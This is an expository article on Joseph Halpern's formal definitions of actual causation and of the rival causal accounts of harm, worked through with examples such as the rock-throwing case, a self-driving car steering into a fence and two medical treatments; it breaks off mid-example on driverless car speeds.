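# Joseph Halpern on causality, harm and formal guarantees for safe AI

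## Halpern's work and his test for what caused an outcome

Joseph Halpern (1953–2026) was an Israeli-American computer scientist who gave exact mathematical definitions of knowledge, causation, responsibility and harm, concepts that mostly philosophers and lawyers had worked on. He took a PhD in mathematics at Harvard in 1981 and taught at Cornell University from 1996. He died of cancer on 13 February 2026, aged 72. The Cornell Daily Sun's *'A Renaissance Man'* (2026) reprinted his favourite description of himself, as a mathematician by degree who calls himself a computer scientist and talks to economists about a subject that mainly philosophers study.

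His most honoured paper, written with Yoram Moses, was about common knowledge, which is what everyone in a group knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. Halpern treated the computers in a network as parties that know facts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Joseph Y. Halpern* credits him with showing that some facts that all the parties may know at the outset can never become common knowledge. The paper won the Gödel Prize in 1997 and the Dijkstra Prize in 2009, according to Computational Complexity's *Joe Halpern (1953-2026)* (2026). He also worked on uncertainty and game theory, ran the computer science section of the online repository arXiv, and led the TARK conferences, where philosophers, economists and computer scientists discuss rationality and knowledge. His three books are *Reasoning About Knowledge*, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* and *Actual Causality*.

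Of Halpern's work, his definition of cause matters most for judging an AI system after something has gone wrong, because his definitions of responsibility, blame and harm all build on it.

### Causal models

Halpern and Hitchcock recall in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that the computer scientist Judea Pearl told Halpern around 1990 that the future was in causality. Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual causation in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. A claim about actual causation says what caused a particular outcome, as in "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer", unlike a general claim such as "Smoking causes lung cancer". Courts and accident investigators need claims about actual causation.

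The definitions work inside a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each one's value depends on the others. In a model of a forest fire, let $L$ be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, let $MD$ be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and let $FF$ be 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation is $FF = \max(L, MD)$. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so lightning starts a fire, but a fire that starts some other way does not make lightning strike.

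Background variables, whose own causes are outside the model, represent whatever determines whether lightning strikes and whether the arsonist acts. Their values are called the context. Halpern mostly considered models without feedback loops, in which the context determines the value of every other variable because the equations can be solved in order.

An intervention models what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value. It replaces that variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation $(M, \vec u) \models [L \leftarrow 0](FF = 1)$ means that in model $M$ and context $\vec u$, the forest would still have burned if lightning had not struck.

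Halpern and Hitchcock argued that it is not circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal information, because the equations only describe what would follow from each possible intervention. The equation for the forest is the same whether or not there was a fire, so what caused a fire cannot be determined from that equation alone.

### The rock-throwing case and the 2015 definition

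The usual legal test for causation is whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. The test fails in a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though nearly everyone wants to call it the cause.

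The model needs five variables: $ST$ (Suzy throws), $BT$ (Billy throws), $SH$ (Suzy's rock hits the bottle), $BH$ (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle) and $BS$ (the bottle shatters). Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, set three conditions. Events $\vec X = \vec x$ are an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ in $(M, \vec u)$ if:

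- AC1: $(M, \vec u) \models (\vec X = \vec x) \wedge \varphi$. The events and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: for some set of variables $\vec W$, whose actual values are $\vec w$, and some other values $\vec x'$ of $\vec X$, this holds: $(M, \vec u) \models [\vec W \leftarrow \vec w, \vec X \leftarrow \vec x']\neg\varphi$. Hold some variables at the values they really had, change the events, and the outcome goes away.
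- AC3: $\vec X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this, "dropping a match and sneezing" could be a cause of a fire.

A but-for cause is the special case in which $\vec W$ is empty. Here is the bottle, worked through:

| Change | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
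| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The but-for test fails in the second row. The third row holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so the bottle stays intact when Suzy doesn't throw. AC2 therefore holds, and her throw is a cause.

The same method does not make Billy's throw a cause. The bottle's breaking would depend on his throw only if Suzy's rock had missed, but it hit. Whichever variables one holds at their actual values, $SH$ stays at 1 and the bottle breaks whether or not Billy throws.

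Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, use a different example, a loan decision, to defend holding things fixed. Suppose an applicant's gender affects the decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. If we hold perceived reliability at its actual value and change gender, the remaining effect is through salary alone. An auditor who accepts one of these routes and objects to the other needs to separate them in this way.

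### Why the earlier versions changed

The 2001 and 2005 definitions let us hold variables at values they never had, so they needed a further condition to rule out false causes, and that condition repeatedly failed. For example, suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it lets us suppose that B shot and C did not.

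The 2005 version fixed this case but gave wrong answers in others. If a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, the antidote counts as a cause of the drinker's survival, because the definition allows one to suppose that the coffee was poisoned. In an election won 17–2, adding a third candidate who gets no votes makes the two losing votes causes of the winner's victory. Under the 2015 definition, the losing votes are not causes, and neither is the antidote by itself, though the antidote and the absence of poison together still count as a cause.

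Under the simplified 2015 definition, if lightning and a match would each have burned the forest on its own, only the two together count as a cause. In the survey talk *Actual Causality*, Halpern conceded that this sounds wrong in English and suggested that what people ordinarily call a cause is often one part of a cause in his sense.

In a pollution example, company A dumps 100 kilograms into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, A alone is a cause and B is not even part of one, although the law would typically hold B accountable too. Halpern thought the right answer in this last case was unclear and left B's share to a separate measure of blame.

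Halpern wrote that he knew of "no way to argue convincingly that a definition is the 'right' one" and hoped only to show that his was useful.

### The choice of variables

If the model of the bottle had only $ST$, $BT$ and $BS$, it would have the same form as the forest fire model and would not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Under the 2005 definition, which Halpern and Hitchcock used, each throw is a cause, while under the 2015 definition only the two throws together are. Halpern and Hitchcock concluded that if we want to call one event the cause rather than its rival, the model must include a variable whose value depends on which of them was the cause. Lawyers already use such variables, as when they use the side on which a bullet entered the body to show whose shot killed the victim.

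The forest fire example shows how much a modeller's choice of variables can change what counts as a cause, even when the weather and the arsonist's conduct stay the same. With only three variables, for lightning, match and fire, the lightning and the match are a cause only together. The modeller can add variables for how the fire came about: through lightning alone, through the match alone, or through both. If the first two are held at 0 and the lightning is removed, there is no fire, so lightning is now a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is the match. If the modeller adds only the variable for "match alone", lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of one.

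Halpern called this a feature, since the variables express what the modeller cares about. It is also an invitation to the arsonist's lawyer.

Halpern and Hitchcock argued that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once someone has chosen them, the world determines the equations, and anyone can in principle check them. A traffic engineer may attribute a car crash to the road design, a sociologist to the pub by the highway and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup, and a suitable model supports each answer. Halpern and Pearl had conceded in *Causes and Explanations* that "ultimately, the choice of model is a subjective one".

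There are still grounds for attacking a bad model:

- Two variables should not stand for logically connected events, such as saying hello and saying hello loudly, because one cannot intervene on them separately. The "match alone" variable breaks this rule unless it stands for some distinct physical process.
- A variable needs enough values. To show that soldiers obey a major over a sergeant, the model must let the two give conflicting orders.
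- The verdict should settle down as one adds detail. If it flips back and forth, a lawyer has good reason to object to whichever version the other side prefers.

These rules show that some models are misleading, but they usually don't narrow the choice to one. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) repeats the view that building a good model is "more of an art than a science".

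### Normality

In the coffee story, the victim survives if there is no poison or if there is antidote. This equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire, yet most people call lightning a cause of the fire and do not call the antidote a cause of survival. A definition based only on equations has to treat the two alike. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, called this the problem of isomorphism. They also described a problem of disagreement, in which people agree on every equation but not on the cause. For example, when a neighbour fails to water someone's flowers and the flowers die in the heat, philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's neglect was a cause.

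Their remedy was normality, a ranking of situations by how typical or proper they are. AC2 requires an alternative situation in which the outcome does not happen. With normality added, that alternative counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

In one example, Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors, and doctor 1 is assigned to treat him. Doctor 1 forgets, and nobody treats Billy. Any of the other 99 doctors could have treated him, so by the equations all 100 omissions are but-for causes of his illness the next day. Halpern and Hitchcock ranked the possible situations by how normal they are, with higher numbers less normal. The assigned doctor treating Billy has rank 1, nobody treating him has rank 2, and some other doctor stepping in has rank 3. The alternative in which doctor 1 treats Billy counts because it is more normal than what happened. The alternatives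 in which another doctor treats him are less normal and do not count, so doctor 1's omission is the only one left as a cause.

Halpern also uses normality to grade causes as better or worse. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a department's assistants are allowed to take pens from the front desk, but its professors are not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the pens run out. Both acts are but-for causes, yet people mostly blame the professor. Halpern explained that the professor's act is the better cause because undoing it leads to a more normal situation than undoing the assistant's.

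The normality ranking gives people a second thing to argue about. Halpern and Hitchcock admitted that a modeller can defeat any causal claim by ranking what happened as more normal than every alternative. They pointed to statistics, moral rules, institutional policies and the proper working of machines as sources for a defensible ranking, but these can conflict.

Even their own treatment of the coffee example contains a mistake. They gave rank 1 both to coffee with only the antidote and to coffee with only the poison, and under their rule a tie is enough to make the antidote count as a cause again. Halpern's 2015 paper avoids this by treating the two situations as incomparable.

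### The officer, the spy and the dispute over switches

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) gives a harder case. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a suspected enemy. One soldier obeys orders, while the other is a spy who does the opposite. Whatever the officer decides, one of the soldiers shoots and the victim dies.

If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots and the spy does not. If we remove the order but still keep the spy from shooting, nobody shoots, so the order is an actual cause of the death. If the officer instead stays silent, the spy shoots and the loyal soldier does not. Adding an order while still keeping the loyal soldier from shooting means that nobody shoots, so by the same reasoning the officer's silence caused the death. The first verdict sounds fine, but the second sounds much less plausible.

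Beckers and colleagues noted that one could appeal to the moral difference between ordering a killing and not ordering one. If situations are ranked by propriety, those in which the officer orders the shooting rank below those in which the officer does not, so the order still counts as a cause but silence no longer does. Ranking by habit may not help, because both alternatives require a soldier to act out of character. They set the matter aside as a problem for theories of causation in general, which they called "not yet a fully solved problem".

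Philosophers call this structure a switch, after a story about a railway engineer who sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so most philosophers hold that flipping the switch does not cause the train's arrival. Under the 2015 definition, the answer depends on which variables the model includes. If it has variables for which tracks are blocked, the flip is not a cause. If it instead has one variable for whether the train took the left track and another for the right, the flip is a cause, and Halpern needed normality to rule it out.

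However, a switch closely resembles a backup. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had lost their nerve. Nearly everyone calls the trainee's shot the cause, but the equations differ from those for the switch only by one extra variable, for the supervisor's readiness.

Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions of actual causation since 2020, often arguing that rival accounts cannot tell these two structures apart. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, objected that they had changed their minds about what the difference is. Their early papers attributed it to the structure, and later ones to whether an event deviates from a norm. Beckers then changed the assassin story so that a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervising surgeon stands ready to operate. The structure is the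 same, but the backup's conduct is now proper, and the later definitions imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient's survival.

The same example seems to be a problem for Halpern's use of normality. The trainee's operation would count as a cause only by comparison with an alternative in which two surgeons leave a dying patient untreated, and that is hardly as normal as what happened.

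Beckers also doubted the method of judging definitions by test cases, since there is no agreement on the right verdict for many of them. Halpern had similarly observed that ordinary people sometimes look for an active physical process and sometimes ask what would have happened otherwise. If so, no single definition is likely to match all their judgments, and anyone who applies one to a real accident should say which definition they used and why.

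### Causes without causal models

Halpern's November 2025 paper with the Cornell computer scientist Rafael Pass makes the definition adjustable. Its core idea is that A is a cause of B if both happened and, for some true fact C, B would not have happened if A had not happened and C had still held. As before, A must contain nothing unnecessary. In the bottle example, C is the fact that Billy's rock did not hit.

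This wording doesn't require equations. It works with any theory that determines which "what if" statements are true, including the standard one in philosophy, which is based on the possible situations closest to the actual one. It therefore covers causes that the 2015 definition cannot express, such as "one or the other of these events" or a person's belief that a vaccine works. Halpern and Pass proved that the new definition agrees with the old one in causal models if C is limited to plain statements of variables' values.

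It also permits backtracking, where supposing a different event means supposing a different past. If neither child throws in the closest situation where Billy does not throw, then Billy's throw is a cause of the broken bottle after all. Including the context in C rules this out.

If C may be any "either/or" statement, anything becomes a cause of anything, but if all such statements are excluded, the verdicts can differ from those of the 2015 definition. In one example, Bob runs from a room containing a bomb that a 100-digit code would disarm, and the bomb explodes. By the 2015 definition, his running was a cause because he could have typed the right code. By the stricter version, it was a cause only if he would have typed the right code had he stayed. Halpern and Pass found the stricter version more reasonable here, but preferred the 2015 verdict when the code has a single digit. Park, Yang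 and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, have since built a probability theory of "what if" statements that does not need interventions.

### How hard causes are to find

Halpern wanted to apply his definition to computing problems, such as finding the line of code behind a failure, which have hundreds of variables rather than the five in textbook stories. A brute-force test of whether Suzy's throw was a cause tries every subset of the three variables other than her throw and the outcome, which makes eight subsets. In a model with 300 variables, the same test tries $2^{298}$ subsets, or about $5 \times 10^{89}$.

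Halpern proved that deciding whether given events are an actual cause is DP-complete. A DP problem combines an NP task, where a proposed solution is quick to check even if it is slow to find, with a co-NP task, where a counterexample is quick to check. Here the NP task is to show that AC2 holds, which one can check by solving the equations once, given the right variables to hold fixed. The co-NP task is to show that AC3 holds, and a smaller set of events that also satisfies AC2 is a counterexample. If the candidate is a single event, AC3 holds automatically and the problem is NP-complete. No known method is guaranteed to solve such problems in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

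Aleksandrowicz, Chockler, Halpern and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, placed the 2005 definition one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems, so the 2015 definition is faster to compute as well as simpler.

Exact solvers exist, but they handle only yes/no variables and require every equation. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents an approximate search that runs in polynomial time. It begins with single changes to what happened, keeps the most promising ones, and extends each by changing one more variable or holding one more fixed, until the outcome disappears. The user sets how many candidates to keep, and keeping more makes the search slower but more complete. One variant works backwards from the outcome along the causal graph, and another handles systems that behave partly at random.

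The method can use a simulator that runs "what if" cases instead of the equations, which helps with systems whose inner workings nobody can write down. It also needs a rule for scoring how close a change comes to preventing the outcome. Reyd and colleagues have no general way to design this rule, so someone must design one for each problem. They tested the method on one family of models, in several sizes and variants, and on a collection of small random models.

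The approximation also makes positive findings easier to verify than negative ones. When the search finds a change that removes the outcome in a deterministic model, anyone can confirm it by rerunning the case, although the events identified may include some that a fuller search would have shown to be unnecessary. When the search finds no evidence that a component was a cause, the component may still have been one.

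## Deciding whether a system harmed someone

Knowing what caused an outcome does not settle whether someone was harmed. If a self-driving car injures its driver by steering into a fence to avoid a worse crash, it has caused the injury, but the driver and the manufacturer may still disagree about whether it harmed him.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers and colleagues wanted an exact definition because autonomous systems make decisions that can harm people, but lack the informal understanding of harm that guides human decisions. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act also relied on the word, using "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and some of the people the Commission consulted had asked it to define the term. Philosophers had not agreed on a definition. In 2012 Ben Bradley called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions.

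Philosophers most often discuss the counterfactual comparative definition of harm, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This definition gives the wrong answer in two well-known cases. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before being hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by this account it did not harm him. Or suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this account Batman harmed him.

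Beckers and colleagues handled the heart attack example with Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause. For the golf clubs example, they needed to introduce a default utility.

### Conditions H1 to H3

They add three things to a causal model: a variable $O$ for the outcome, a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each possible outcome, and a default utility $d$, the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. They also make causation contrastive, asking whether doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused outcome $o$ rather than $o'$. As before, we may hold other variables at their actual values while we change $x$ to $x'$.

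An event $X = x$ with outcome $o$ harms a person if, for some alternative $x'$:

- H1: $u(o) < d$. The person ends up below the default.
- H2: there is an outcome $o'$ with $u(o) < u(o')$ such that $X = x$ rather than $X = x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

The harm is strict if the same alternative also satisfies:

- H3: $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is what would have followed from $x'$ with nothing held fixed.

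In Batman's case, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him (he was already dead) and remove the heart attack. He then lives, so H2 holds. If the default is being alive, H1 holds too, and the heart attack harmed him.

H1 would not be enough by itself. Some diseases allow only temporary relief, so even a successful operation leaves the patient below the default of good health. It would be odd to say that the operation harmed the patient when every alternative was worse.

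### The car and the fence

A self-driving car carrying Bob detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It would hit that car in 8 seconds, but its design standard allows a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob. The crash injures him. Not being injured has utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. The default utility is 1.

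| What the car does | What we hold fixed | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Steers into the fence (what happened) | – | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| Does nothing | The fact that Bob did not hit the stopped car | 1 |
| Alerts Bob, who avoids the crash | Nothing | 1 |

The manufacturer's model has only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1, and H2 holds because of the third row. H3 fails because doing nothing would in fact have left Bob at 0. The car therefore harmed Bob, but not strictly. The manufacturer can admit this and still argue that the car was right to steer into the fence. Beckers and colleagues point out that this defence is always available when harm is not strict, because the alternative would then have caused strict harm.

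Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. His model therefore has a third option. If he is right about his driving, H3 holds for that option, since 0.5 is less than 1, and the car strictly harmed him.

Both sides can accept H1 to H3, the same utilities and the same default. They disagree about whether alerting Bob belongs among the options and what he would have done. What he would have done is a factual question, though a hard one. Which options belong in the model is less clearly factual, because the manufacturer chose what the car could do. If a court accepted the manufacturer's list without question, a company could avoid findings of strict harm by building cars with fewer options.

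### The default utility

In the golf clubs example, Beckers and colleagues take the default to be Robin's utility without clubs, since nothing in the story entitles Robin to expect any. H2 still holds but H1 does not, so Batman failed to benefit Robin without harming him. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought new clubs every season for Robin, his caddy, the default would plausibly be Robin's utility with new clubs, and Batman would harm Robin by keeping the clubs himself.

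Tipping works the same way. A waiter in the United States depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so a customer who leaves nothing harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same customer does no harm. The equations and utilities can be identical in the two countries, so the difference in harm comes only from the default.

An obvious objection is that the choice of default can decide the verdict. Beckers and colleagues accept this and regard it as a strength, because it shows what people are arguing about. They describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital disagree about the default. The family says that a human would probably have caught the tumour. The hospital says that using the system is the best policy, so one should compare the death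 only with outcomes that were possible under that policy. Halpern and Hitchcock had earlier made a similar point about causation, that a lawyer has to argue for the norms or defaults behind a causal claim.

This reply is fair, but a court could not use it to choose between the family and the hospital. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for setting the default, and a developer that sets its own default can pick one that clears it of harm.

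In a 2025 manuscript, *Causality, normality, and harm*, Halpern and Spencer van Koevering gave a rule for setting the default, based on the ranking of situations by normality that Halpern had used for causes. Halpern sent the draft that December to the voting theorist Jérôme Lang, who describes it in *Causality, Harm, and Elections* (2026). The default is the utility of the situation that the person likes least among the most normal ones. For an American waiter, that would be the smallest tip that customers normally leave. Lang cited the work as a manuscript in May 2026, and no published version seems to have appeared.

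Lang tested the rule on the US presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes, and with it the presidency. Ralph Nader received about 97,000 votes in the state. If Al Gore would certainly have won had Nader not run, and a Gore victory is the default, then Nader's candidacy harmed Gore's supporters and most of Nader's own, which Lang calls "backfire harm".

But nobody knows that Gore would have won. Suppose instead that either man could have won without Nader, and that both results are equally normal. Gore's supporters like a Bush victory less, so it becomes their default. Bush did win, so they are no worse off than their default. H1 therefore fails, and under the rule Nader harmed none of them. Yet they would surely have preferred an open race to a certain defeat. The rule seems to miss the harm of losing a chance, which is common in medicine. Lang suggested that causal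 models allowing several possible outcomes might fix this.

Even without that problem, the rule only moves the argument from the default to the normality ranking.

### Harm against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, kept the counterfactual comparative account and made it exact. A talk by Richens had prompted Beckers and colleagues to look closely at harm, but the two groups reached different definitions. Richens and colleagues compare what a person got with what they would have got from a default action $\bar a$. If an agent did $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the result was $y$, the harm is

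$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

To calculate the harm, one uses what happened to update the probabilities of hidden facts, such as the patient's genes, then works out what the default action would have led to and averages the shortfalls. Cases in which the default would have been no better count as zero. In the golf club story, the default is for Batman to keep the clubs. He did keep them, so there is no shortfall and no harm. If he were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm Robin.

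Richens and colleagues wanted a measure of harm that an AI system could use to choose its actions. In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance either rescales the investment or cancels it, but never makes the $10 trade. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough does make the trade. If the default is to leave the investment alone, losses that the market would have caused anyway do not count as harm by the assistant.

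For harder cases, Richens and colleagues measure harm along chosen causal paths. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, who has $2, and sets off an alarm that stops a better thief from taking both dollars. Total harm counts every effect of the theft, and it is zero because Bob would have ended up with $0 if Alice had done nothing. Direct harm leaves out her effect on the other thief, and it is 1 because Bob would then have kept his $2. Now suppose Alice shoots a captive, who dies painlessly instead of being tortured to death. The equations are the same, but most people say she harmed Bob and not the captive. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting.

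Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives a modeller another way to get a preferred answer, with no principle to guide the choice. Their own conditions don't distinguish the two stories either, unless the default changes. With a default of $2 for the man and survival for the captive, both acts are harm but not strict harm. To distinguish them, one would have to argue that a captive facing certain death has a lower default.

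### The allergic patient and the robbery

In the best counterexample to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm, a doctor prescribes a standard, reliable drug to a patient, who then has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor harmed the patient, though by accident. The definition compares an action with a default action, and the natural default here is to prescribe the standard drug. Richens and colleagues themselves mention clinical guidelines as a source of defaults. The prescription is therefore compared with itself, and the harm comes out as zero. A default utility avoids this because it can be set by the patient's expected state of health, which need not result from any particular action.

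Richens and colleagues answer that the default action is only a baseline, and that calling it the default doesn't imply moral approval. When people ask whether a drug harmed a patient, they usually mean compared with no drug, and with that baseline the harm is positive. Drug trials also need a baseline, and no formula determines it. Beckers and colleagues reply that if any action can serve as the default, the notion of a default adds little. They are right that the question "did this harm the patient?" then has no answer until someone supplies a baseline, but their own definition also requires someone to supply a default utility.

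The best case against Beckers and colleagues' definition adds a robber to the golf club story. Batman has no duty to give Robin his clubs and keeps them. Neither of them knows that Eve plans to rob Robin, or that she would not dare to if he were holding a club. She robs him. The definition has to count Eve as harming Robin, so the default utility must be higher than his utility after the robbery. But Robin would also have escaped the robbery if Batman had given him the clubs, so H1 and H2 hold for Batman as well. H3 also holds, so Batman's keeping the clubs counts as strict harm. Richens and colleagues think that Batman only failed to benefit Robin, and their definition gives that result if the default action is keeping the clubs.

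Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict and deny that it is a problem. They argue that being robbed is much worse than not getting a present, and that Batman can harm Robin without doing anything wrong, just as a forest fire can harm people without being to blame. In another example, Alice steals money from Bob's account and Eve, out of pity, puts the same amount back. Bob is at his default, so by H1 nobody harmed him. Richens and colleagues insist that stealing is harmful whether or not someone repays the victim, but Beckers and colleagues think that this confuses harm with wrongdoing.

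Their reply is consistent, but it gives "harm" a weaker meaning than the word has in most laws and codes of ethics. A rule that only prohibited a system from causing harm would forbid Batman's innocent choice and permit a theft if someone else later made up the loss, so it would need a separate test of blame.

The reply works less well for a drowning soldier. An officer can swim out to rescue him or stay on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer swims out, and another will shoot him if the officer stays. The officer stays, and the soldier dies. Now suppose the officer swims out, but hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. The soldier survives, so by H1 and H2 staying on the bank harmed him. It also counts as strict harm, because H3 excludes only alternatives that would have been worse, and swimming out would have been equally bad. The doubt here is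 about whether staying caused the death. The case has the same structure as the officer and the spy, which Beckers and colleagues set aside as unsolved.

### Two treatments, four figures

Both groups analyse a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment 80% of patients survive, so a system that compares only survival rates cannot distinguish the treatments, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

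To say who would have lived under another treatment, we need to know how the risks overlap. Both groups assume that three facts about a patient are independent: whether they would survive untreated, whether treatment 1 works on them and whether treatment 2 would kill them. For example, the share of patients who would die untreated, whom treatment 1 does not help and whom treatment 2 would save is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. For every 100 patients, this gives:

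| Patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | live | live | live |
| 10 | live | live | die |
| 24 | die | live | live |
| 6 | die | live | die |
| 16 | die | die | live |
| 4 | die | die | die |

Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default action and count the patients who die but would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 has no such patients, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 has 10, shown in the second row, so its harm is 10%.

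Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2023), in *Quantifying Harm*, take being cured as the default utility and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 leaves 20 patients dead. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of them, so giving treatment 1 instead caused their deaths. Nothing would have saved the other 4, and holding any fact fixed doesn't change that result, so the harm is 16%. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients before the disease can, as Batman's heart attack killed him before the cannonball could. It causes all 20 deaths, including those of patients the disease would have killed anyway, so its harm is 20%.

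If treatment 2 is not available, the only alternative to treatment 1 is no treatment. Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would also have died untreated, so the harm from treatment 1 falls from 16% to 0, although its effects on patients are unchanged. Richens and colleagues object that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective than treatment 2 for that 16% of patients, not harmful to them. Their own formula also gives 16% when treatment 2 is the default action, so this figure depends more on the choice of comparison than on the theory of causation.

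The theory of causation matters for the last row. If we counted only deaths that some alternative would have prevented, treatment 2 would also score 16%, from the second and fourth rows, and the two treatments would tie. Beckers and colleagues therefore prefer treatment 1 solely because, under treatment 2, the drug rather than the disease kills 4 patients in 100 who would have died whatever the doctor did.

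Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default action, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. By Beckers and colleagues' own method, the hospital would harm the 46 patients who die untreated and whom at least one of the drugs would have saved. This is a strong objection to minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues propose maximising utility minus harm times a weight $\lambda$. Treatment 2 then scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so no treatment scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 3.

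Two of the four figures depend on the independence assumption. By the method of Richens and colleagues, the harm of treatment 2 would be 0 if it killed only patients who would have died untreated, and 20% if it killed only patients who would have survived untreated. The 16% for treatment 1 could also be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on how many of the patients who die under one treatment would also die under the other. An ordinary trial cannot determine either figure, because each patient gets only one treatment.

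Changing the baseline from one comparison to the next causes a further problem, which *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) illustrates with an invented tuberculosis example. Without treatment, one patient in six dies and the rest keep a dormant infection. With strong antibiotics, half are cured but have side effects, and half develop highly resistant tuberculosis, which is bad but better than death. With weak antibiotics, one in six is cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form, which is still worse than the dormant infection.

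At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A hospital that switches whenever a new drug helps at least as many patients as it harms would switch twice. At least two thirds of its patients would then be worse off than if it had never treated them, so the same test would favor going back to no treatment. This circle arises because the hospital changes its baseline at each step and counts patients without considering how much each one gains or loses. The rule of Richens and colleagues avoids the circle if the default action stays fixed, because each treatment then gets a single score.

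## Measuring harm and assigning blame

Conditions H1 to H3 settle only whether someone suffered harm. A hospital or car maker choosing between options that all harm somebody also needs to know how much harm each one does. In the extended 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues give a formula. If doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused outcome $o$ rather than $o'$, the harm relative to that alternative is

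$$\max\{0,\; \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\}$$

where $d$ is the default utility and utilities can now be any numbers. The harm done by $x$ is the largest such figure over all the alternatives, or zero if $x$ did not cause the outcome.

Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The default utility is 0.2, but the most she could have left was $5, which gives a utility of 0.05, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30 and leaves $20, the waiter could have received more but still gets the default utility, so the harm is zero. An assistant that maximised the waiter's utility would hand over all $30, while one that minimised harm would accept any tip of $20 or more.

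### Small risks and the speed of a car

When nobody knows which context is the real one, the simplest approach is to multiply the harm in each context by that context's probability and add the results. Beckers and colleagues test this on a manufacturer that can program its driverless cars to drive at the speed limit or at 80% of it. A trip at the limit has a one in a million chance of killing the driver, and the slower speed halves that risk. Arriving on time has utility 1, arriving late 0.9 and dying −1,000,000. The default utility is 1.

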